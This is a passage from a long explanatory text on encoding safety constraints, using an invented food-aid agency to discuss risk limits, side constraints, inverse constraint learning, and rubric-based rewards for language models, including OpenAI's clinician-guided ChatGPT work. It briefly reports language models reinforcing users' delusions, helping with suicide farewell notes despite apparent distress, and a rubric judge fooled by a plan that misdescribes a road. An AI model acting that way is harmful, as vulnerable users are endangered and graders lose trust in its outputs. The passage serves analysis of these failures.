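| Probability of at least one assault | 18% | 1% | How often assaults happen and whether they cluster |
| Average of the worst 5% of rounds | 1.4 | 4 | How many people the worst attacks hurt, and how often these happen |

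The limits that protect best against a disaster depend on the information that is hardest to get. If a mass attack has a 1% chance of happening in any round, the agency has an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 rounds, in which case its records would give a CVaR of zero. Somebody would have to supply the missing case, for example from a premortem or the history of a similar region. The agency can then calculate CVaR with that case included, but the result is only as good as the guess about the case's probability.

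This is a strong argument for the plainer constraints that STPA produces. A planner can apply the rule "No site whose only route passes armed men" without estimating how many assaults would follow. It can use the rule to remove sites before it starts to optimize, and nothing later in the search can restore them. Because the rule is so simple, it also removes sites behind harmless checkpoints and doesn't address dangers on the remaining roads, so a numerical limit is still useful for comparing those roads.

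### Whether a side constraint can be absolute

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted side constraints with the goal of minimizing the total number of rights violations. Someone with that goal would violate one person's rights to prevent two similar violations elsewhere. A side constraint forbids this because it limits what a person may do regardless of the total. Nozick defended side constraints on the grounds that people live separate lives, so someone sacrificed for the greater good gets nothing in return.

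The engineer's limit on expected assaults differs from Nozick's idea in two ways. It caps a total, so the planner can trade one woman's safety for another's. It also covers harm that other people commit. The agency assaults nobody when it chooses a site near the checkpoint, and a strict follower of Nozick might say that only the soldiers violate anyone's rights. A rule closer to Nozick's would restrict the agency's own conduct. For instance, it might forbid the agency to send one village past the soldiers in order to keep the soldiers away from three others.

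Risk is the main difficulty for any absolute rule. A ban on any chance of assault would forbid every distribution, as would a literal reading of Standard 2.4, while a ban only on harm that was certain would never apply. The obvious solution is to set a threshold for the chance of assault, such as 5%.

"Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (Jackson and Smith 2006) shows what is wrong with using a probability threshold to decide when an absolute rule applies. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If he is doing it on purpose, shooting him may be permissible. If he doesn't know about the danger, he is innocent, and an absolute rule forbids killing him. Nobody can be sure which is true, so the threshold lets a rescuer shoot if the probability that he is innocent is low enough. Now suppose there are two such skiers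 on separate slopes, and for each the probability of innocence is just under the threshold. The rescuer may shoot each skier when the cases are judged separately, but she may not shoot both, because the probability that at least one of them is innocent is over the threshold.

The food agency would face this problem every week. If each of ten sites has a 4% chance of an assault, each is below a 5% threshold. But the chance of an assault at one or more of them is about 34%, so the programme as a whole exceeds the threshold. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) generalizes the dilemma to any theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. Such a theory risks being irrelevant to real decisions, being absurdly demanding, or permitting two acts individually while forbidding them together.

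Defenders of constraints can answer by applying the threshold to each person. Suppose the agency requires that nobody face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of assault in a round. Plan B passes at 1 in 50,000 if everyone shares the risk, and plan A fails at 1 in 2,000. Opening a second site in another district doesn't change the risk to anyone at the first, so ten acceptable sites remain acceptable together. This also fits Nozick's view that people are separate. But the paradox returns when the same woman walks the road repeatedly. After 50 rounds at 1 in 10,000, her chance of having been assaulted is about 1 in 200. The agency would need to limit each person's risk over a whole year, and choosing a year is as arbitrary as choosing the threshold.

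Another answer is to make the rule about care instead of outcomes. The agency could accept an absolute duty never to use a road without a current assessment, or never to ignore the officer's warning. It can always fulfil these duties, even when it can't remove the risk. The explanatory note to Standard 2.4 takes this approach. But an agency can complete every assessment and still send people into danger, so rules about care need a limit on the danger as well.

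The people who walk the road may accept the risk in exchange for food. Their opinion should count for a lot, and a ban that closes the only site against their wishes is hard to defend. But a hungry woman might agree to walk past the soldiers even if the agency could have offered a better site.

The simplest reply to Smith and Jackson is that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is not deeply different from driving at 50, but a speed limit works better than asking each driver to weigh the risks. A fixed limit also works better for the agency, which saves money whenever it decides that a risk is acceptable. Their argument is a serious problem for someone who believes that a moral rule has infinite weight, but much less of one for an agency that chose its limit as a practical safeguard and can adjust it.

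### The case for weighing harms openly

A limit still puts a price on assault but leaves it unstated. When the agency keeps to plan B at $8.00 per household, it spends $8,333 for each assault it prevents. That seems well worth paying, but the $40,000 could instead feed another 10,000 households at $4.00 each. If those households would otherwise go hungry, and some of their children would die, the limit harms people too, and the planner's output doesn't show that harm.

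Separate limits can also direct money to places where it prevents fewer assaults. Suppose one district meets its limit at $3,125 per assault prevented and another has to spend $300,000 to prevent one. The same $300,000 could prevent 96 assaults in places like the first district, if enough such places exist. An agency that cared only about the total number of assaults would move the money. Someone who agrees with Nozick would reply that the woman in the second district has a claim of her own, which safer roads for strangers don't satisfy. Both positions are reasonable, and the agency can't decide between them just by choosing an algorithm.

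The planner could at least make the trade visible by reporting the price, which the multiplier already contains, with every plan, such as "meeting this limit costs $8,333 per assault prevented". Where the planner chooses between whole plans and the multiplier doesn't settle on a value, the agency can divide the added cost by the number of assaults prevented, as with plans A and B. A figure of $8,333 would give nobody a reason to relax the limit, but $2 million would be a reason to check the estimate, look for a third site or ask the people concerned what they would prefer. Someone who doesn't gain from cheap deliveries needs to read these reports, or they will be used to argue for weakening any limit that costs money.

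A limit and a penalty also work well together. As with the five-kilometre rule, a planner with only a limit has no reason to improve on a plan that passes. Suppose plan C costs $5.60 per household and leads to 0.05 expected assaults. With plan B at $5.50, a planner with only the limit of 0.5 picks plan B, because both plans pass and plan B is cheaper. If the agency adds a penalty of $10,000 per assault, plan B comes to $57,000 and plan C to $56,500, so the planner picks plan C. The limit still excludes plan A, even if plans B and C become so expensive that a planner with only the penalty would choose plan A.

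## Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

Someone has to name a harm before it can be turned into a limit or a penalty. Some experts can't put a danger into words, and others have good reasons to keep quiet, but their behaviour may still reveal it. If the drivers of the invented food agency have a short, cheap road to the school and never take it, an unwritten constraint probably rules it out. *Inverse constraint learning* (ICL) is a family of methods for finding such gaps in records of expert behaviour and turning them into constraints.

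ICL is named after *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people want from what they do. ICL usually takes the goal as known and infers what people won't do to reach it.

### How surprising an unused road is

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an early version of the idea. If an expert travels safely and a higher-scoring route was available, the method treats that other route as unsafe. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) makes the inference probabilistic. In its model, people usually but not always choose the better option, and the probability of a route is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Forbidding some routes makes the remaining ones more likely, so the algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases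 the probability of the recorded trips.

Suppose the drivers can take a school road with a score of 2, a river road with a score of 1 or a hill road with a score of 0. With nothing forbidden, the model gives the school road a 67% chance on each trip. If all 20 recorded trips used the river road, the chance under that model that nobody took the school road is about three in ten billion, so the algorithm forbids that road.

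But nobody took the hill road either. Once the school road is forbidden, the model predicts that drivers will take the hill road 27% of the time, so the chance that none of 20 trips would use it is about one in 500. The algorithm may therefore forbid the hill road too, although the drivers may have just picked the better road every time.

The method forbids a road only if doing so raises the average log-probability of a trip by more than a chosen threshold. Forbidding the school road raises it by 1.09, and then forbidding the hill road adds another 0.31. A threshold of 0.05 therefore forbids both roads, 0.5 forbids only the school road, and 2 forbids neither. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step in using their algorithm and cite an effective range of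 0.01 to 2. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar setting that penalizes large sets of constraints. In either case, an engineer has to choose the number because the drivers' records don't supply it.

### The two-player form

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, recast the problem as a game. One player finds the best policy under the current constraint, and the other finds the constraint that best separates that policy from the experts'. In a slightly simplified form, the two players solve

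πₖ = arg max over π of *J*(π, *r*ₖ), subject to *J*(π, *ĉ*) ≤ δ, for each task *k*

*ĉ* = arg max over *c* in *C* of (1/*K*) Σₖ [*J*(πₖ, *c*) − *J*(πₖᴱ, *c*)]

where "arg max" means whatever makes the expression largest, and:

- *K* is the number of tasks, such as villages to supply, and *k* is one of them;
- *r*ₖ is the reward for task *k*, which the method takes as known;
- πₖ is the first player's best policy for the task, and πₖᴱ is the experts' policy;
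- *c* is a possible constraint, which gives high values to forbidden situations and low values to allowed ones;
- *C* is the set of constraints under consideration, and *ĉ* is the current guess;
- *J*(π, *f*) is the expected total of *f* for somebody who follows policy π, so *J*(π, *r*ₖ) is the reward earned and *J*(π, *c*) is the amount of violation;
- δ is the violation that the first player may get away with.

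The first formula is the usual constrained decision problem with a guess in place of a known limit. In the first round nothing is forbidden, and the planner sends every truck down the school road. The drivers never use this road, so the second player gives it a high value. The planner then switches to a track behind the barracks, which the drivers also avoid, and the second player gives that a high value too. In the full version, the second player compares the experts with the policies from all rounds so far, so the school road keeps its high value after the planner switches to the track.

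Kim and colleagues proved that if *C* contains the true constraint and the game runs long enough, one of the constraints it finds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the experts' and is almost as safe. This guarantee covers the tasks that the experts demonstrated, but it doesn't mean that the constraint is correct, because two constraints that differ only where experts never go fit the records equally well. To identify the true constraint exactly, their theory requires a distinct expert policy for each combination of situation and action. With 100 road junctions and four possible directions at each, that is 400 policies, and the constraint must have reduced the expert's reward in each of them.

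Records of a single task tend to produce far too many prohibitions. Kim and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty. The algorithm inferred imaginary walls when it learned from one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but it roughly recovered the real walls when it learned from all ten together. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work. The food agency should therefore pool records from drivers who supply many villages, since a road that is useless for one destination may be the obvious choice for another.

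### The tree and the point of no return

Even with plenty of records, inverse constraint learning (ICL) may learn to rule out situations that make the harm unavoidable, rather than only the harm itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a driver trying not to hit a tree in a forest. The *failure set* consists of the situations in which the car has already hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also includes every situation from which the driver can no longer avoid the crash, such as being two metres from the trunk at full speed.

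The first part of their proof is short:

1. A driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube, because a crash would then be inevitable.
2. A driver who never enters the tube never hits the tree, because the tree is inside the tube.

"Avoid the tree" and "avoid the tube" therefore allow exactly the same trips and have the same best policy, so we can't tell which the driver had in mind from safe trips alone, however many we observe.

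The algorithm recovers the tube in the first round if the expert visits every situation outside it and none inside it. In that round, the second player gives each situation the value ln(ρ_planner / ρ_expert), where ρ_planner and ρ_expert are how often the planner and the expert are in that situation. The planner is still unconstrained and acts partly at random, so it visits every situation at least occasionally. The ratio is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. Real experts don't visit every safe situation, but records of many tasks come closer to this assumption than records of one.

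Qadri and colleagues checked the result in simulation with a car, a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations by trained software rather than human drivers. They tested an agile car and one that turned slowly and had less control over its speed. The learned constraint for each car resembled the tube they had computed directly, and it was larger for the less agile car.

The learned constraint therefore depends on how the demonstrator moves. An agile car given the sluggish car's constraint will avoid places it could easily have left. A sluggish car given a moderately agile car's constraint will also be too cautious, because it adds its own safety margin to the one already built in. The constraint transfers well only from a car so agile that its tube is hardly larger than the tree.

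### Learning from convoys with escorts

Now suppose that the invented agency's records come from truck convoys with armed escorts, which pass the checkpoint every week without trouble. An escort lets a convoy get out of situations that would end badly for other people. If the records contain only locations, ICL will learn that the checkpoint is an acceptable place to be, and the planner will then send families past it on foot, without an escort.

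This is consistent with the finding that constraints transfer well from agile systems to less agile ones. In that analysis, both systems have the same failure to avoid, and the planner has a model of how the second system moves, so it can calculate a new margin. The food planner can't do this because it has no model of how soldiers treat women walking home with food. Once the women are at the checkpoint, it may already be too late to keep them from harm.

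The opposite error is also possible. Trucks can't turn round on a narrow embankment, so drivers without an escort may avoid the whole embankment if it leads to the checkpoint. A planner that learned from these drivers would also rule out the embankment for villagers who could leave it by a footpath long before reaching the soldiers at the checkpoint.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems that move differently, then forbidding only what all of the constraints forbid. They haven't tested this, and it could be dangerous here because escorted convoys pass the checkpoint, so including them would remove it from the list. The agency would do better to record whether people had an escort, a vehicle or a heavy load, and to learn from the routes of families who agree to share them. Chou and colleagues reported that their method generalizes across systems,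 but it requires knowing how the system moves and what its controls can do. Engineers often know this about a robot, but nobody has a comparable model of people crossing a checkpoint.

### Habit, prejudice and a truck that is too wide

People avoid places for reasons other than danger. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use ICL to build a filter that corrects a robot's unsafe actions. Their method compares experts with a standard controller. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the experts depart from that controller for reasons other than safety, the algorithm can learn to treat harmless situations as forbidden.

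Shah and colleagues try to separate personal preferences from shared constraints. Their algorithm, MOCI, groups the recorded trips by preference and forbids a place only if doing so makes the whole collection of trips more likely. They tested it on a simulated grid with two types of traveller, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, neither of which could enter water. From ten trips of each type, MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares that nobody had visited. On a grid of 25 squares, its average squared error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong square. Two older methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, equivalent to about six and nine wrong squares.

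Sorting the travellers into groups seems to explain little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with only one group, its error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, compared with 0.023 for two groups. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The engineer must also specify the number of groups in advance.

Sorting also can't help with a habit that everyone shares. If all the drivers belong to one ethnic group and avoid a village where another group lives, their trips look the same as if the village were dangerous. The planner would then cut the village off from food and record the decision as a safety rule. Records from drivers of different backgrounds would help, and so would asking the villagers.

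Experts may also avoid something because of their equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) is about competent people who demonstrate a task inefficiently because the controls for steering the robot limit them. Its method scores progress towards the goal rather than the person's actions, so the robot can find faster ways to do the task. Similarly, if an agency's trucks are too wide for a bridge, its drivers' routes will avoid that bridge, even though the motorcycles it buys later could cross. But software that looks for faster routes needs some way to tell whether drivers avoided a bridge because their vehicles didn't fit or because they chose not to cross it.

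### Dangers that no expert came near

If drivers have never had a reason to visit a valley, their absence is almost no evidence of whether it contains landmines. ICL may forbid the valley because it is unfamiliar. Or it may leave the valley open because no route through it scored well, which becomes a problem if the valley is mined and a new warehouse makes it attractive.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that requests new demonstrations where they would be most informative. It estimates how uncertain it is about the constraint at each point, then picks a start and a goal so that the expert's best path should run along the uncertain part of the boundary. It located obstacles more accurately than random requests did, both in simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadcopter and on a real robot arm with seven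 joints. The agency could use the same principle on paper by asking the officer how she would travel between two villages on either side of the valley, since it shouldn't send a driver to skirt a possible minefield.

Another approach generates the missing unsafe examples. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from a short stretch of an expert's record and change the actions slightly. A model trained on the safe records predicts where the changed actions would lead, so nobody has to carry them out. If the predicted result scores better than the expert's, including an estimate of later rewards, the algorithm treats it as forbidden. The reasoning is valid if the expert's behaviour is the best possible within the rules, because a better alternative must then break a rule somewhere.

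In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area that the algorithm learned overlapped with the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main competing method, scored 0.43, although it also had examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, the algorithm produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. For one walking robot, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000.

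But the invented examples stay close to the recorded trips, so they don't reach the valley. Zhang and colleagues also list prediction quality away from the demonstrations as a limitation. And drivers are rarely perfect. If a driver doesn't know about a harmless short cut, the algorithm will find it and forbid it because it scores better than the driver's route.

### Rules that depend on what has already happened

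Drivers may use a road every morning but refuse to use it after dark. If the records omit the time of day, an algorithm will infer from the regular traffic that the road is allowed at all hours. Adding the time to each record solves this case, but some rules depend on the order of events, such as "stay off the bridge until the patrol has crossed it."

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn rules of this kind as formulas built from words like "always", "eventually" and "until". They keep the two-player game, but the second player creates formulas by combining and mutating earlier ones, and favours those that the experts' behaviour satisfies and the first player's behaviour violates. On four simulated tasks, their method had the fewest violations of the methods compared. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot, which had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting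 it.

A formula scores zero if any expert trip violates it. This works when the experts always follow the rule, but if one driver crossed the bridge early to get a sick child to a clinic, the correct formula would score zero.

### When the known reward is wrong

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) infers constraints from the difference between what experts did and what would have earned the most reward, so it depends on the reward being specified correctly. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. Most methods therefore treat the reward as known and search for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour.

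If the reward is wrong, the algorithm can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. For example, if the planner's costs leave out a toll on the school road, the road will seem cheaper than the routes drivers take. The algorithm will then infer that the road is forbidden, and that constraint will remain after the toll is abolished.

The error can also hide a real danger. Suppose an old map makes the school road look so long that it scores −2 instead of 2. The model would then predict that drivers choose it on only 3.5% of trips, and the chance that 20 trips would all avoid it is 49%. The model could therefore account for the avoidance without a constraint, even if the drivers avoid the road because of the soldiers.

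MOCI estimates people's preferences as well as the constraint, but it only weighs features that the engineer has listed, so it can't discover a harm the engineer left out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both a measure of harm and a limit on it from people's preferences instead of demonstrations. The officer might find it easier to choose the safer of two plans than to demonstrate one, but she could judge only the dangers visible in the plans.

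### Staying close to what experts did

Some methods don't identify the constraint. Kim and colleagues describe one that treats all unfamiliar behaviour as unsafe and only combines trips that experts have already made. It needs no reward, but it may do very badly on a new task. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) maximize the reward while limiting how far the system departs from the experts' behaviour. They tested this method in a simulated marble maze.

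Their later method, SafeQIL, is more flexible. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a situation comes from the experts' records. Familiar situations receive the normal reward, while unfamiliar ones receive a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training also discourages the algorithm from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than what experts did in a similar situation. This steers it back toward situations the experts' records cover.

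Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks. People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each task. The table shows the average results.

| Task | Safety cost without constraints | Safety cost with SafeQIL | Human safety cost | Reward with SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 0 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 0 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
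| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 0 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but never to zero. The people had no violations on any task and earned more reward on three of the four, so the tasks didn't force a choice between safety and success. Older methods had problems too. On the first task, one version of the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had a safety cost of 62.6, higher than with no constraint.

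### Using a gap in the records

Nearly all of these tests involved robots or simple grids, and most took place only in simulation. The exceptions are small. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people walking around an obstacle, and the robot arm and the peg were real. None of the studies used records of aid work. Their obstacles also don't react to anyone, whereas armed men may move in response to the trucks.

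The food agency therefore shouldn't use an inferred constraint to open a road, because a lack of evidence against the road may only mean that escorted convoys used it. It also shouldn't use one to close a road permanently without asking why people avoid it. The most sensible use is to find interview questions. The planner could show the officer that no driver has taken the school road in 20 trips, although it is the cheapest, and prompt for a reason. If the reason is a toll, the engineer corrects the costs. If it is the soldiers, the officer and the engineer can write a proper constraint that also covers people on foot.

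Even this use can expose someone. If the officer has quietly moved the convoys because a survivor told her in confidence about an assault, an algorithm that compares trips before and after would find the road and the date of the change. The agency should let the officer withhold those trips from the training data and rely on her mark against the road instead.

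## Rubrics, principles and examples as training signals

Suppose the invented food agency also uses a language model to draft its distribution plans. Developers can train such a model on experts' written criteria as well as on records of what experts do. The protection officer could list what a good plan contains, or read pairs of plans and pick the better one. Either way, software turns her judgment into a reward, and training makes high-reward plans more likely.

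### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a judge, often another language model, scores an output. Training with one typically works as follows:

1. Experts write the criteria and give each one a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the same request.
3. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. Software turns these decisions into a reward. A simple formula is Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
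5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle starts again.

When a rubric adds up points, a plan can make up for a serious failure by meeting other criteria. Suppose the officer's rubric gives eight points for keeping recipients away from armed men, four for getting everyone home in daylight, three for a recent road assessment, three for consulting the women's committee and two for staying within budget. A plan that sends families past the checkpoint but meets every other criterion scores 12 out of 20. A plan that avoids the checkpoint and stays within budget, but meets no other criterion, scores 10, so training favours the first plan. The engineer can prevent this by giving zero to any plan that fails the first criterion. But the judge only reads the plan, so a plan that wrongly describes the road as free of soldiers will pass.

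*Principles* are broader than rubric criteria and usually apply to every request. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model replaces human annotators and uses written principles to choose between answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) points out that the model considers only one principle at a time, which leaves it unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict.

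The main alternative is to learn from experts' judgments of examples. Annotators pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is the score. An answer that scores one point higher should be preferred 73% of the time, and two points higher, 88%.

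The officer's verdicts can convey distinctions the officer couldn't put into words. But a reward model trained on them doesn't include a list of reasons, so it's hard to tell whether it learned to avoid soldiers or just the word "barracks". By contrast, the agency can read a rubric, argue about it and change one line when the checkpoint moves.

### What clinicians changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used both kinds of expert input to protect ChatGPT users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the project. It covered users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were at risk of suicide or self-harm, or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

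OpenAI mapped the possible harms, began to measure them, asked outside experts to check its definitions, retrained the model and measured again. Its written criteria were detailed guides, called *taxonomies*, to what such conversations look like and how a model should and shouldn't respond. The clinicians also wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the model's answers, and gave general advice. They therefore supplied both criteria and examples, but OpenAI didn't report how much each contributed.

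The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are and how much the model improved.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in answers that fell short of the taxonomies, in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
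| Drop in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard cases, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

These percentages are small, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of users at more than 900 million a week. If the October percentages still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

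Rarity also makes the conversations hard to find. Among a million messages, about 500 show signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 450 real cases and about 5,000 harmless messages, so only about one flagged message in 12 would be a real case. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

The automated scores are the weakest evidence of improvement, because the same taxonomies guided the training and defined a good answer in the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance used cases where existing models had done badly, so those models would naturally score low on them. On two of OpenAI's older self-harm tests, scores rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

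The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because they cover more than 1,800 answers and don't depend on an automated judge. But the comparison with GPT-4o also reflects any other improvements between the two models, so it can't isolate this project's effect.

### When the experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they rejected answers, because that affects how often they would agree by chance. If they rejected half, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would give a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If they rejected a fifth, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19.

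*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement on a harder rating task. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models on eight factors, using shared instructions and a rubric on which the researchers had calibrated them. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings of the same answer are no more alike than their ratings of different answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

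The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. Some consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different but coherent approaches. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture.

Adding annotators won't remove this kind of disagreement, and averaging their scores can hide it. If one psychiatrist gives an answer five points because it keeps a frightened person talking, and another gives it one point because it delays emergency care, the average is three, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve such differences.

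Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, and a short written exchange gives them less information than a patient would. OpenAI's question about whether an answer was desirable was also simpler than eight five-point scales. Still, the hypothetical food agency should collect each protection officer's ratings separately. For a harm as serious as assault, it could train on the lowest rating instead of the average, though it would then reject more safe sites.

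### What later tests found

In a February 2026 update, OpenAI said it was testing its models on simulated long conversations and that a California court had combined several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the court had examined the facts.

A criterion applied to one message can miss a danger that builds up over many. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a model can use in later conversations. Clinicians advised on when to write a summary, how much earlier context might matter and for how long. In long single conversations, OpenAI's internal measure of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how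 many unsafe answers remained.

In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published a broader, independent test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 versions of models from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Because models from several companies improved, the result doesn't show how much OpenAI's work with clinicians achieved.

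The remaining failures tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the test, most models were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and similar requests, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A planner could fail the same way if someone asked it only for the cheapest trucking schedule to a site the officer would have rejected.

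Physicians and other clinicians have also written many test criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI worked on with its physician network, scores answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. When a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one required action, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. A rubric that rewarded only recognition would have given these answers full marks. The clinicians' labels for individual turns in a conversation were too unreliable to use, however, so separate criteria don't solve every problem.

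### What written criteria leave out

Even careful experts can only put into a rubric what they can express. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared judgment stated criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from seven fields, none of which was protection work. The judgments were real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. From these, they built 42 tasks in which software had to predict the decision.

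They compared three kinds of predictor:

- *Programs* carry out fixed checks, such as whether a code change passes its tests.
- *Programs and rubrics* together add criteria that a language model judges, such as whether a programmer has explained what changed and why.
- A *full model* learns directly from the texts and people's decisions, and can also use the scores from the criteria.

The researchers used several search methods to generate candidate criteria, then refined the wording and tried different judges. They also looked for misleading clues, such as the time of day someone posted a story, and removed or corrected for them.

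The researchers scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a text people favoured above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated what share of the full model's advantage over guessing the written criteria could match:

share = (AUC of programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share was 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is the *articulability gap*. The table gives the shares for each field.

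| Field | Share that written criteria captured | Differences within the field |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | At least 85% | As low as 72% on one task |
| Mathematics | At least 85% | As low as 74% on one task |
| Law and policy | At least 85% | |
| Journalism | At least 85% | |
| Humour | About 85% | Programs alone captured only about a third of what written criteria did |
| Creative writing | 61% to 66% | No gap for experts' "best of" lists, but a 43% gap for readers' votes |
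| Academic peer review | 61% to 66% | 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations |

These are shares of what the full model could predict, which is only part of human judgment. They also depend on how well the researchers removed misleading clues. In one check on the story votes, correcting for more of these clues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards 0.73.

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (correlation 0.46). This is consistent with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group. But Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. No expert in the fields wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor or programmer might have supplied criteria that the software missed.

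Choosing texts by written criteria also lost some of the preference that the criteria didn't cover. The researchers had language models write 18 answers to each prompt and added answers by people. The answer that the full model ranked first came at about the 70th percentile under the written criteria, while the answer ranked first under the written criteria came at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. No person judged these mixed sets, and the researchers didn't train a model on either reward, so the result only suggests what training might do.

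The human-written texts came with people's actual choices. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model predicted those choices more accurately than predictions based on the criteria did. The difference was especially large for citations. When the two disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

### The allowance for rare criteria

Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate how much the criteria they hadn't found could add. Their limit has two parts:

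value of missing criteria ≤ *G* × μ / (1 − μ) + *s* × *v*.

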